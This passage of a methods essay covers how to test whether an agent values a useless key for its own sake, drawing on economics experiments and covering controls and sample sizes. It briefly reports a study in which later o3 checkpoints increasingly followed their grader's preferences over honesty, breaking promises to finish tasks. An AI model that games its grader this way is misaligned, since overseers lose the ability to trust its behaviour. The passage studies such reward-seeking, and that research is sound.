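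A tester could instead put three keys at the end of the detour in some rooms and one key in others. If collecting three keys takes no more steps than collecting one, noise alone should produce the same rate of detours in both rooms, while an agent that values each key should prefer three. Equal rates would be weaker evidence, because the agent might value having a key but not having more of them. Similarly, when each token cost the giver 3 cents, people in the experiment gave 7.7 tokens if one other person received 6 cents per token, but only 4.9 if three others received 2 cents each.

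### Letting errors fall both ways

Another solution is to set the payoffs so that even a selfish player sometimes does best by giving. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, did this with 48 economics students in groups of four. In each period, every student received nine tokens, and the computer drew a new value between 1 and 20 points for keeping a token. A token given to the group's fund paid each member 6 points in half of the experiment and 10 points in the other half. If keeping a token was worth 3 points and giving it returned 6, a selfish student would do best to give all nine, so her only possible error was to keep some.

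Palfrey and Prisbrey assumed that each student gives her tokens when the value of keeping one, divided by the return from giving it, is below some cut-point. The cut-point is 1 for a selfish student, higher for an altruist, and lower for someone who would pay to keep others from gaining. To estimate it, they tried every possible cut-point and chose the one that misclassified the fewest decisions. The estimate for all students together was 1. Their estimates from a probit model were within 0.05 of 1 in every condition.

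They then estimated a separate cut-point for each student in each of the four parts of her session. About 30% of these cut-points matched the selfish rule exactly, and two thirds were within 3 points of it. The rest were split evenly between generous and spiteful. In 60% of cases, fewer than a tenth of the student's decisions broke her own rule. The abstract attributes the excess giving to random variation and "a few altruistic players", but by these estimates there were about as many spiteful players as altruistic ones.

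Some of this spread is probably measurement error. Each cut-point is estimated from ten periods, and ten random values between 1 and 20 leave gaps of about two points on average. When several cut-points fitted equally well, Palfrey and Prisbrey chose the one closest to the selfish rule, which makes the peak there look sharper than it is.

The most useful result came from excluding every decision in which a selfish student should give and could therefore err by keeping. The remaining contributions were about as large as those in earlier experiments, so the same students seemed generous when those decisions were left out.

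This also explained an odd result that James Andreoni reported in 1988. People who met new partners every round gave more than people who stayed in one group, although only those who stayed could gain from a reputation for generosity. Palfrey and Prisbrey found the same cut-point in both conditions but more errors among people with new partners, which raises giving when people can err only by giving.

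Palfrey and Prisbrey's results are hard to reconcile with those of Goeree and colleagues. If a student weights other people's earnings at 0.10, a token that pays 6 points to each of three others is worth an extra 1.8 points to her. Her cut-point should be 1.3, well above what Palfrey and Prisbrey found. Their students played many rounds and saw what their groups did, which may have discouraged generosity. Goeree and colleagues also mention that Palfrey and Prisbrey found a significant warm glow in a 1997 paper, but no altruism that grew with the benefit to others. Both experiments find a great deal of noise, but they leave the size of people's altruism uncertain.

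An equivalent test for the key would include rooms where the key lies on the shortest path, so that avoiding it makes the route longer. If v and the bias are both zero, the agent should switch from taking the key to leaving it at the point where both routes are the same length. The tester can estimate the switching point by counting misclassified choices, as Palfrey and Prisbrey did, without assuming that the noise follows the logit rule. But the two kinds of room may differ in more than route length, because an agent that walks straight to the square picks up a key on its path without taking any separate action, whereas the students did much the same thing to give a token as to keep one.

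The students made fewer errors as they gained experience, but their average contribution stayed at about 3.58 tokens. An experimenter can therefore treat behavior that persists with practice as better evidence of a preference. Unlike people, a policy that no longer learns makes as many errors on its thousandth trial as on its first, so this test doesn't work on it. Comparing checkpoints is only a partial substitute, since further training can change v as well as the noise.

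### Pricing the same outcomes twice

In the experiments described so far, the experimenters knew what a selfish player should do. That is harder to know when the thing a person might value for its own sake also affects the outcome. For example, a manager who refuses to delegate may enjoy being in charge, or she may expect to do the job better herself.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured the enjoyment separately in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2014). Participants played in pairs, a principal and an agent (here a person, not a program). Whoever held the decision right chose one of two projects and an effort level, which was the percentage chance that the project would succeed. Higher effort cost more. The principal started with the right and stated the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand it over. She also chose the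 effort she would make herself if she kept it.

In one of the ten games, the principal received 220 points if her preferred project succeeded, 190 if the agent's did, and 100 if the project failed. Her own best effort was 60%, which cost 36 points and left her with 136 on average. If the agent chose his own project and an effort of 40%, she also averaged 136. A principal who was indifferent to risk and to control should therefore demand 40%. One who demanded 50% turned down outcomes worth up to 145 points to keep a lottery worth 136.

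These averages ignore the principal's attitude to risk. In the second part of the experiment, each principal therefore priced two lotteries, the one she got by keeping control and the one she got by delegating at her stated minimum. The experimenters presented them as plain lotteries, in random order among the others from her ten games, without saying where they came from. For each, she named the smallest sure payment she would accept instead. The computer then drew a random offer, and she received it if it was at least as high as her price. If she had treated the two lotteries as equal only because she enjoyed control, she should now value the delegation lottery more.

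On average, the 69 principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher. The difference was positive for 83% of them and appeared in all ten games. When the experimenters doubled the payoffs, the difference in points roughly doubled.

To limit error, Bartling and colleagues tested the participants' understanding, showed each principal both lotteries side by side, and let her revise her choices. They argued that any remaining confusion would add noise without favouring control. The predicted minimums partly support this. They were 40% in six games and 60% in the other four, so someone who chose minimums at random, averaging about 50%, would seem to like control in the six games and dislike it in the four.

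Bartling and colleagues also considered the 15.8% of cases in which principals chose the lowest possible minimum, 1%. These principals might have preferred delegation even more strongly than the scale allowed, which would inflate the estimate. In an extra experiment, the researchers asked principals who had made this choice how much they would pay to delegate, and in 30 of 31 cases the answer was nothing. They also checked for a general illusion of control by offering to sell participants the right to roll the dice themselves, and 91% of the principals would pay nothing for it.

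Errors in the pricing task are more worrying. The computer drew its offers from the range between a lottery's two payoffs, and an unsure participant might name a price near the midpoint of that range. In the game above, the control lottery pays 64 or 184 points and the delegation lottery pays 100 or 190. The midpoints are 124 and 145, so someone who priced both lotteries at the midpoint would show a premium of 17% without caring about control. The same calculation for the other payoffs gives premiums from −3% to 55%. Participants were surely more careful than that, but even a slight pull towards the midpoint would usually raise the estimate.

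A second measure avoids this problem because it depends only on the choices in the first part. The delegation lotteries also had average payoffs that were 7.1% higher. This figure does not correct for risk attitudes, and errors in the principal's own effort can inflate it, because any wrong effort lowers the value of keeping control. In the example, however, she would have to miss the best effort by about 30 percentage points for such errors to produce 7.1%. A positive value of control therefore seems well supported, but the 16.7% may be too high.

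Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023), in *The intrinsic value of decision rights*, repeated the experiment and report confirming the results for individuals "with remarkable accuracy". Overall, teams valued control about as much as individuals did. An earlier version of the paper (2020) adds that the value was often not significantly different from zero in teams that reached decisions smoothly. A replication that uses the same pricing task would reproduce any bias in that task.

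A tester can use the same idea to measure how much weight an agent gives to extra steps. She records the outcomes of taking and leaving the key, for example reaching the square in 28 steps or in 20, and offers the agent the same two outcomes where there is no key. If a language model chooses the longer route almost as often without the key, it gives little weight to extra steps, and its detours for keys are weak evidence that it values keys. A small policy network cannot name a price for a lottery, but it can choose between a long and a short route. Such choices are also better for testing language models, since stating a price introduces its own errors.

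### Offering the thing for nothing

*Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016) came closest to the test with the useless key. Participants could pay to learn early whether they had won a lottery, even though knowing could not change anything.

In each trial, participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over, one every three seconds. They could choose between two sets of cards. In one, a majority of black cards meant a win and a majority of red cards meant a loss. The other looked the same but was unrelated to the result. The informative set was free or cost 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won, so the average price was half the stated one.

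The 40 participants in the main analysis chose the informative set in 44% of trials and gave up 2.9% of their available winnings to do so. They chose it less often as the price rose. These results don't show that they valued information, because noise alone can produce both that rate and that response to price.

Bennett and colleagues report that participants bought the information at a rate significantly above zero at each price, and treat this as inconsistent with maximising reward. However, participants who tried to maximise reward but sometimes made errors would produce the same result. The free trials are much better evidence because neither option loses anything, so noise alone predicts that participants would choose the information 50% of the time. They chose it significantly more often than that. The experimenters varied which set was informative and which key selected it, so that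 a liking for one label or one side of the keyboard would not produce this effect.

They also compared two models of the choices. Both used the logit rule with a separate noise setting for each participant and allowed for accidental key presses. In the first model, participants cared only about money. The second also gave each participant a parameter, k, for how much she disliked remaining uncertain. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The first model predicted fewer informative choices than each participant made.

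No noise setting lets the first model explain someone who usually buys the information for 1 cent. This is why the second model still won clearly when Bennett and colleagues left out the free trials. (On their criterion, where lower is better, it scored 718 against 1,032.)

A second experiment, with 40 new participants, changed how fast the cards turned over. Participants chose the information more often when it arrived faster. The effect was small and only just significant, but it supports the view that participants valued the information, because speed did not change its price. Speed serves the same purpose here as the others' gain in the public-goods game.

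It is still unclear where the value comes from. Bennett and colleagues show that a bonus for gaining information predicts the same choices as a dislike of uncertainty. Similarly, a choice curve can show that an agent gives up reward for keys, but not whether it is drawn to having a key or avoids being without one. Participants with a higher k also made noisier choices. This link may be real, but the estimates of k and noise come from the same four choice rates, so an error in one could also produce an error in the other.

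A tester can easily copy the free trials with agents by building rooms in which the route through the key is exactly as long as the route without it, and mirroring them to cancel any preference for left or right. An agent that places no intrinsic value on keys (v = 0) and has no other bias should take the key half the time. The result indicates the direction of a preference but little about its size, because an agent with very little noise would take a free key nearly every time even if it valued keys at a hundredth of a step.

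The model comparison needs more care with agents. Experimenters working with people could vary the labels and positions of two similar card sets, but a tester cannot remove an agent's bias towards the key's colour or shape in this way. Bennett and colleagues also checked that participants' choices stayed stable over seven blocks, to rule out early exploration of the task as the only explanation. An agent with fixed weights and no memory between trials passes that check automatically.

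### Separating the shift from the slope

The noise can change between conditions, as it did between partners and strangers. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson and colleagues (2014) measured value and noise separately in each condition. Participants chose between two slot machines after seeing some payouts from each. In some games they had seen more payouts from one machine, so choosing the other would teach them more.

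The researchers plotted how often participants chose the less familiar machine against the difference between the machines' average payouts so far. If participants value information for its own sake, they choose that machine half the time even when its average is somewhat lower. This gap in averages is the information bonus, which corresponds to v + b in the choice-curve equation for the key. The slope of the curve, which corresponds to 1/τ, gives the noise.

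Participants had either one choice left or several. When they had several, they placed a larger bonus on information and also chose more noisily. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of exploration, one directed at information and one random. A simple count of how often people chose the less familiar machine would have combined the two.

The same confusion can easily arise with keys. Suppose an agent with no interest in keys has a noise scale τ of 0.02 in one kind of room, and takes a four-step detour to a key, which lowers its return by 0.036, in 14% of trials. In another kind of room, it does so in 29% of trials. Its τ may have doubled to 0.04 there, or it may value the key at 0.018 with τ unchanged. If the detour were eight steps, the noisier agent would still take the key in 14% of trials, but the agent that values the key would take it in only 6%. If the key required no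 detour, the noisier agent would take it in 50% of trials and the agent that values it in 71%.

Participants in the longer games could use what they learned to make later choices, so the bonus that Wilson and colleagues found there was not a value for useless information. A tester who finds a shift in an agent's curve has the same problem if the agent can carry the key into later rooms in the same episode. In that case, she should end the episode at the square.

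## Which baselines and controls does the test need?

An agent that takes a free key more than half the time might value the key itself. It might also prefer yellow objects, tend to move left, or have failed to detect that the room has no door. The test needs a separate control for each of these alternative explanations.

### A sham object

A sham object matches the key in appearance, position and what the agent must give up to get it, but was never useful in training. If yellow keys open doors, the sham could be a blue key that opens nothing. A general tendency to walk towards small bright objects should affect both, so the tester can measure the bias b with the sham and subtract it.

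Suppose the agent can reach the square by two equally long routes, one of which has an object on it. When the object is the key, the log-odds of taking that route are 0.3 (57% of trials). When it is the sham, they are 0.2 (55%). Neither route takes extra steps, so with a noise scale τ of 0.1, the choice curve gives v + b = 0.03 for the key and b = 0.02 for the sham. The estimate of v is therefore 0.01, or about one step. Without the sham, the tester would have estimated 0.03. The two rates differ by only two percentage points, so the tester will need many trials.

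The subtraction assumes that the agent is equally noisy with both objects. If τ were 0.15 in the rooms with the sham, b would be 0.03 and v would be zero. It is safer to estimate τ separately for each object and compare their indifference prices.

The agent should also be equally familiar with both objects, because it may approach or avoid a sham that is new to it. The tester can put shams in the training rooms, but a detour for a sham lowers the agent's return there, while a detour for a key it needs does not. The agent might then prefer the key in the test only because it has learned to leave shams alone. The tester can avoid this by placing the training shams on the shortest route, where the agent can collect them without lowering its return. However, such a sham accompanies success as reliably as the key does, so the agent may come to value it too. If the tester uses one sham of each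 kind, the sham that requires a detour probably gives too high an estimate of v, and the one on the shortest route too low an estimate.

No two colours are perfectly matched. The tester can make blue keys open doors and yellow keys open nothing in half of the training runs, and swap the colours in the other half. If agents prefer whichever colour opened doors in their own training, the colour itself can't be the reason.

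Sham objects also have equivalents in tests of language models. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, studied how far phrases such as "Recommended by audio experts" sway a model that recommends products. A model might favour any product with an extra sentence, so they tested a phrase against a neutral sentence of the same length. A further control compared two neutral sentences, which should produce no preference. *Same Dangerous Objective, Opposite Advice* (2026) pairs each of its 25 main choice problems with a control in which the options differ only in a tag or presentation detail that the user has no reason to care about.

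### Swapped positions and labels

If the key is always on one side of the room, the sham doesn't remove a bias towards that side. The tester should run each room in mirror image and swap the key and the sham. Buecheler and colleagues did both with their products. For each pair of products and each price, they made six calls in each of four arrangements, varying which product carried the phrase and which came first.

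The test needs to swap positions and labels separately. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model that chose between images picked the first one too often, and not only because it was labeled A. When two-character codes with no natural order replaced the labels A to D, the model still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% for uniform choice.

Averaging over swapped positions can make a strong position bias look like indifference. A model that always takes the left-hand route gets the key every time it is on the left and never when it is on the right, which averages to 50%. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) therefore reports how often a model's choice changes when the options swap places. For GPT-5.6-Terra, this happened in 18.8% of the pairs that had a clear winner. The paper scores a pair as a tie if the model's choice changes with the order, so position bias pulls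 the scores towards 50%.

Averaging the percentages also understates a small v. Suppose the agent chooses between a key and a sham at the same price, and v adds 0.1 to the log-odds of choosing the key. If being on the left adds 2 to an item's log-odds, the agent takes the key 89% of the time when it is on the left and 13% when it is on the right. These rates average 51%, which would put v at only 0.004. Averaging the log-odds, 2.1 and −1.9, gives 0.1 and the correct v of 0.01.

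An agent can perform equally well in mirrored rooms and still have a position bias. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their ordinary grids and found no significant change in success or accuracy. But those grids had random walls, so a drift to the right would help the agent in some and hurt it in others, leaving the average about the same. The tester should compare how often the agent takes the key in each orientation.

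### The same map without the object

To find out how often the agent would have crossed the key's cell anyway, the tester removes the key, leaves everything else in place, and counts the crossings.

Arghal and colleagues built a grid with two equally short paths to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. They also ran the grid without the key, but they don't report how often the model crossed the key's cell, only success, accuracy and the overlap between the two sets of paths. The reported results therefore don't show how much the key changed the model's choice. The key added about 17 percentage points if the model took that path half the time without it, but only about 2 if the model already took that path 65% of the time.

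If the agent crosses the cell more often when it contains a sham than when it is empty, objects in general attract the agent, and only the further increase from sham to key can reflect the key's history in training. The tester can also compare the agent's behavior on the empty map with that of the simulated agent that places no value on keys. A mismatch means that the simulation has the wrong noise.

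### Prices from a subsidy to a clear loss

The tester should vary the price to separate value from noise. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of the product with the phrase in eight steps, from 0% to 26% above that of its rival, to find the premium at which the model chose it half the time. Six of the phrases or framings won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the premiums that offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. The choice rates at equal prices did not show this difference.

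Their prices start at zero, so they can't measure how much a model dislikes a phrase. If the model chooses the product less than half the time at equal prices, they report only that the premium is zero or less. Leaving out negative prices would be a serious gap in the key test. Suppose the agent tends to steer around objects, with a b of −0.02, but values the key at 0.01. Its indifference prices are then −0.02 for the sham and −0.01 for the key. A tester who starts at zero sees the agent avoid both, and can estimate the indifference prices only by extending the fitted curve beyond the prices she tested.

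The test therefore needs subsidies, meaning rooms where the agent loses reward if it leaves the object behind. The tester can build two corridors to the square, put the object in one, and lengthen either. With a v + b of 0.03 and a τ of 0.1, the agent takes the key 89% of the time when leaving it adds 20 steps, and 18% of the time when taking it adds 20 steps. Corridors without side turnings are best, since each turning adds another chance of a random error.

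On a grid where the agent moves one cell at a time in four directions, two routes between the same cells always differ by an even number of steps. The smallest nonzero return the agent can give up by taking the longer route is therefore 0.018. Because this exceeds the example's v of 0.01, the tester can't bracket v between two nonzero losses with the same object and has to estimate it from the shift of the whole curve.

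She should also run the corridors with no object in either. This shows how strongly the agent responds to length alone, and gives a τ unaffected by any value the agent places on keys. Buecheler and colleagues included a similar test of price sensitivity without any phrases, and they mention that a model may read a high price as a sign of quality. A language model might infer from a stated fee that a key must be useful, which is a reason to make the agent take extra steps for the key instead.

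### A dominated option for the lapse rate

The tester measures the lapse rate by offering a dominated option, one so much worse than the alternative that ordinary noise should almost never lead the agent to choose it.

An example is a corridor that ends in a trap, where the episode stops without a reward. The agent needs to have met such traps in training. If it could have reached the square in 20 steps, entering the trap reduces its return by 0.82. With a τ of 0.1, the logit rule predicts that it enters the corridor about 0.03% of the time. If it does so in 4% of trials, nearly all of these are lapses, and if lapses are evenly split between the two routes, the lapse rate is about 8%. This would hardly change choice rates near 50%, but it would account for most of the pickups when a pickup reduces the return by 0.6.

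The tester should run the trap corridor empty, with a sham, and with a key. If the agent enters it in 1% of trials when it is empty or has a sham, and in 4% when it has a key, its lapses are biased towards keys. An agent that values the key at 0.01 would not give up 0.82 for it, so this excess points to a habit of going to keys regardless of the reward lost.

Buchanan and Foster also included dominated options, but a model passes their test as long as it is more likely to choose the better portfolio than the worse one. It could choose the worse one 40% of the time and still pass, so a perfect score doesn't show how often the model lapses. The trap corridor should replace the ordinary alternative in rooms separate from the main test. If it were a third route in the main test, it could shift the odds between the other two, as dominated portfolios did in Buchanan and Foster's menus.

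### Uselessness, information and competence

The tester has to prove that the key is useless. In a small grid, she can compute the shortest route to the square from every cell, with and without the key in hand. If the two lengths are always equal, the key can't help with this task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly uses a graph algorithm to find the highest possible return in each level. Its test levels have ten keys and three chests, so only some keys are useful, and it is harder to tell which pickups were pointless than in a room without doors, where all of them are.

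The agent must also be able to tell that the key is useless. Showing it the whole room removes any reason to fetch the key as a precaution, but the agent may still misread what it sees. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the map from their model's internal activations. Of the actions that were wrong on the real map, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were imperfect, so this figure is uncertain, but the model probably did sometimes act on a mistaken picture of the room.

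With a language model, the tester can ask in a separate run whether the room contains a door and whether the key shortens the route. She can also add to the instructions. The prompt that Arghal and colleagues used explained that keys open doors and asked for the fewest steps, but did not state that a key is useless without a door. If adding that sentence stops the detours, the model had probably misunderstood the task. It might also have read the sentence as a request to leave the key alone, so the prompt should include the same sentence about the sham.

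The test needs a control in which the key is useful, because an agent that ignores a useless key might just be unable to fetch keys. Arghal and colleagues' model passed this check, collecting the key and reaching the goal in every run with a locked door.

The test can also make the key slightly useful, for example by having it open a shortcut that saves four steps. This adds 0.036 to the key's worth, so the agent's indifference price should rise by the same amount. If it rises by only 0.02, the agent sometimes overlooks the shortcut or gives saved steps less weight than extra ones. Either problem would make it hard to trust an estimate of 0.01 for the useless key.

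### Different training, and more of it

Some of the key's appeal may come from the network's design or from how the room appears in its input. The tester can check this by training other agents with the same network and the same rooms, but with no keys and a lever that opens the doors. If these agents also prefer the key to the sham, the key's usefulness in training can't explain their preference.

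A second comparison uses agents that often met surplus keys in training, to show how well the same network does once it has learned to ignore them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests, and treats their return as the highest to be expected, because some levels can't be solved. With the standard training method, agents kept collecting too many keys until about 10% of the training levels had a surplus.

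Keys appear throughout the text a language model learned from, so there is no version trained without them. The tester can instead invent an object, teach one copy of the model what the object is for through further training, and withhold that training from a second copy.

Later checkpoints of the same training run help separate a valuation from mistakes that training has yet to remove. If the detours are only mistakes, the agent should pick up both the key and the sham less often after more training in rooms that penalise detours. If the agent values the key and v stays the same, the gap between the two indifference prices should remain as τ falls.

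The gap between choice rates is a poor substitute, as an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model illustrates. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether checkpoints of o3 follow the preferences of the automated grader that scores them in training. The researchers trained copies of each checkpoint on two versions of invented documents. In the first version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the second, these preferences were reversed. An early checkpoint broke a promise to finish the task in 40% of runs with the first version and 24% with the second. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

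The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint may give the grader more weight, or it may give it the same weight and choose less noisily. On a separate set of coding tasks, Højmark and colleagues found that the gap between two parties grew when one of them was the grader but changed little when neither was. A general fall in noise should have widened the gaps between other parties too, so this result supports the explanation that the grader gets more weight. In the key test, the sham provides the same check for a general fall in noise.

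### What each hypothesis predicts

The table shows the pattern each explanation predicts if it alone applies. "Lead" means how much more often the agent takes the key than the sham, in percentage points.

| Control | Noise alone | Bias towards a place or look | Habit of fetching keys | Belief that the key is useful | Small intrinsic valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham, both objects free | No lead | No lead | Lead | Lead | Lead |
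| Positions and colours swapped | No effect | Choices follow the place or colour | Choices follow the key | Choices follow the key | Choices follow the key |
| Key removed from the map | Same visits to its cell | Fewer visits only if its look attracted the agent | Fewer visits | Fewer visits | Fewer visits |
| Rising price | Key and sham fall together | Key and sham fall together | Lead remains at any price | Lead shrinks to nothing | Lead shrinks to nothing |
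| Key in the trap corridor | No extra entries | No extra entries | Extra entries | Almost no extra entries | Almost no extra entries |
| Agent knows there is no door | No effect | No effect | No effect | Lead disappears | No effect |
| Agents never trained with keys | No lead | No lead | No lead | No lead | No lead |
| Later checkpoints | Fewer costly pickups | Bias may remain | Lead may remain | Lead may remain | Gap in indifference prices remains |

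Only the price and trap corridor rows separate a habit from a valuation, and only the door row separates a valuation from a mistaken belief. A test that includes the sham but none of these controls can show that the agent treats the key as special, but not why. An agent can also have several of these tendencies at once.

### What a sham cannot exclude

The sham has none of the key's training history. During training, the agent saw keys shortly before it reached the square, walked towards them thousands of times, and found them useful. Subtracting the sham's effect from the key's leaves everything this history produced, including habits and associations.

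There is a good argument for counting a learned association as valuing, since the definition of v doesn't mention how the tendency arose. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with the case in which a means becomes an end because it used to lead to something good. A tester who dismissed every valuation with this kind of history would dismiss the cases she was trying to detect.

The argument is weaker for a habit. An agent that has learned only to turn towards keys may do so even when the key is behind a wall or it already holds one, and it need not do anything new to get a key. Arghal and colleagues found that 75% of their model's wrong moves in the room without a door went towards the key, although in most runs the model never collected it. Some wrong moves would go that way by chance, but the result also fits a tendency to move towards the key that often stops before collecting it.

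The tester can check whether the agent values having the key by changing how the agent gets it. For example, the key could be behind a wall, out of reach until the agent presses a button that it has learned to use with other objects. An agent that values having the key should press the button if this takes few enough steps, while one that only turns towards keys should walk to the wall. It seems reasonable to say the agent values the key if it gives up some reward to get it in an unfamiliar way, and stops when it would have to give up too much. A fixed tendency to turn towards yellow shapes doesn't count as valuing, even if it produces the same pickup rate in the original room.

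The sham can also remove too much. If it looks a lot like the key, the agent may give it some of the value it places on keys. An agent with a v of 0.02 might treat the sham as worth 0.01, and the tester would subtract half of what she wanted to measure. A less similar sham avoids this but matches the bias less well.

### Calibration with known rewards

To check the whole procedure, the tester can run it on agents whose v she knows. She trains some agents with a reward of 0.02 for picking up a key, some with 0.06, and some with none, then tests them all in new rooms. The test should recover the two rewards and detect no valuation of the key in the last group.

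Training must include rooms without doors, because the agent would fetch a key it needs to open a door whether or not it values the key itself. The network, entropy bonus and length of training should match those of the agent under investigation.

Suppose the estimates are 0.01, 0.03 and zero. The test then detects valuations but halves them, perhaps because the agents also value the sham. An estimate of 0.01 for the real agent would suggest a v of about 0.02, if its valuation spreads to the sham in the same way. If the estimate for the group without a reward were 0.01 instead of zero, an estimate of 0.01 for the real agent would not be evidence of a valuation.

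Højmark and colleagues found a fault of this kind when they calibrated their first method. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please its grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then gave each version documents about one party's taste in programming style and measured how much its code changed. The change was about the same whichever party the documents described, so the method could not identify whom the model had learned to please. The model's reasoning showed why. After reading that EU law required a certain style, the version trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must want it too.

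The method worked once the documents gave two parties opposite preferences. On short programming tasks, each version consistently sided with the party it had learned to please. The method can therefore detect a strong preference whose direction is known, but the key test must also measure the size of a weak one. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuned models are closer to what that test needs because they had numerical targets.

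A calibration agent is informative only if it otherwise resembles the agent being tested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes three criteria for models trained to have a known trait. The model should reliably show the trait, remain as capable as before, and produce natural outputs and internal activations. In the key example, the tester should check that the added reward hasn't made the agent worse at reaching the square, because a change in τ would affect how well the test works.

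A calibration can fail because the agent never learned the reward, even if the test is sound. A reward of 0.01 changes the return so little that the agent may not have learned it. The tester should start with a reward large enough to change behaviour visibly and reduce it until the estimates stop changing with it. If she can read the action probabilities directly, she can tell whether the training or the test failed at that point. If the probabilities still shift with the reward but the estimates from sampled choices don't, the agent has learned the valuation and the test has failed to detect it.

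## How many choices, tasks and training runs are enough?

A test with every control in place can still miss a small v if the tester observes too few choices. An agent with a noise scale τ of 0.1 that values a free key at 0.01 takes it in 52.5% of trials, while an indifferent agent takes it in 50%. In 100 trials, we would expect the first agent to take the key 52 or 53 times, but an indifferent agent would take it at least 53 times in about 31% of such tests.

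### Choices near indifference

Under the logit rule, an agent with no bias picks up a free key with probability 1/(1 + exp(−v/τ)). The slope of this curve at v = 0 is 1/(4τ), so a small v raises the probability above one half by about v/(4τ). The observed share of pickups in n independent choices has a standard error of about 0.5/√n.

Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a preference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the test's power). To meet the first condition, the tester reports a preference only if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To meet the second, the true probability must be another 0.84 standard errors further out. So v/(4τ) has to equal 2.80 × 0.5/√n, which gives

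n ≈ 31(τ/v)².

If the tester compares the key with a sham in separate rooms, both rates have sampling error. Their difference has twice the variance of a single rate, so she needs about 63(τ/v)² choices for each object.

| v/τ | Pickup rate for a free key | Choices needed against a known 50% | Choices needed per object against a sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 130 | 250 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 800 | 1,600 |
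| 0.1 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 12,600 | 25,100 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this kind of calculation to language-model benchmarks, which rarely came with error bars at the time. In its example, detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models that answer the same questions takes 969 questions.

The tester needs far fewer choices if she puts the key on one route and the sham on the other, in the same room. Any bias towards objects in general then cancels within each choice, and the log-odds of taking the key are v/τ. At a v/τ of 0.1 she needs 3,100 choices in total, instead of 6,300 for each object. This assumes that the agent treats the two objects independently when they appear together, which she can check with a smaller set of separate trials.

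A strong position bias increases the number of choices needed to detect a small v. If the agent takes the key with probability p, the number needed is about 7.85/(p(1 − p)) × (τ/v)², which is smallest when p is one half. The left-side bias of 2 in the log-odds from the earlier example raises it from 3,100 to 7,500.

Long detours are inefficient for the same reason. An agent with a τ of 0.02 and no interest in keys makes the eight-step detour in 2.7% of trials. Detecting a small v with that detour takes nearly ten times as many choices as with a key that requires no detour. The tester still needs some long detours to estimate τ and rule out a habit, but she should spend most of her trials near the detour length at which the agent is indifferent.

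Reading the action probabilities directly avoids this sampling error, but not the differences between rooms and between training runs.

### Rare pickups

Suppose the agent makes a long detour for the key in 3% of trials and for the sham in 2%. To tell these rates apart with the same error risks, the tester needs

7.85 × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98)/0.01² ≈ 3,800

trials with each object. With 1,000 trials each, she might count 30 pickups of the key and 20 of the sham. That looks like a large relative difference, but a gap of this size or more would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

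Seeing no pickups also doesn't rule out a low true rate. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can rule out rates above roughly 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. In general, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. The formula gives an interval of zero width for no pickups, and one from −0.7% to 4.7% for two pickups in 100 trials. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated benchmarks with known success rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which runs from 0.6% to 7.0%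 for two pickups in 100, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior.

### Choices from the same training run

These formulas assume independent choices, but choices from the same training run are correlated, because chance differences between runs can make one agent favour keys and another avoid them. The intra-run correlation ρ is the share of the variance in single choices that comes from these differences.

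Suppose the tester averages m episodes in each of R runs, and a single choice has variance σ². Averaging the episodes in one run reduces the random part of the variance to (1 − ρ)σ²/m but leaves the part due to the run, ρσ², as large as before. Averaging over the runs divides both parts by R. The variance of the overall mean is therefore

σ²/(Rm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Statisticians call the expression in brackets the design effect. With 20 runs, 200 episodes per run and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 10.95, so the 4,000 episodes are equivalent to about 365 independent choices. Ten times as many episodes per run would raise that number only to about 396, and it could not exceed 20/0.05, or 400, without more runs. Doubling the number of runs instead would raise it to about 730.

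Reaching the 3,100 independent choices needed for a v/τ of 0.1 would take about 170 such runs. If each agent faces both the key and the sham, however, any run-to-run variation in bias towards objects cancels out. The relevant ρ is then the one for the difference between the two objects, and it may be much smaller.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these sources of variation in a grid world where a red ball was the goal and a green key was a distraction. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network 30 times each and tested every agent repeatedly on the same 64 maps. For the simpler network, the training run accounted for about 1% of the variance in single-episode outcomes, the map for 37%, the combination of run and map for 8%, and randomness within the episode for the rest. Averaging over the 64 maps removed most of the other variation between agents, so the training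 run accounted for 58% of the variance in the agents' average scores.

Reveron-Fonseca analysed how often agents reached the ball, not how often they took the key. How often agents take a useless key may vary more between runs, because training in rooms with doors never corrected this behaviour.

### Rooms that are nearly the same

Repeated trials in the same room are also correlated, so a tester who wants to generalise to other rooms needs many rooms with different layouts, not counting mirrored copies.

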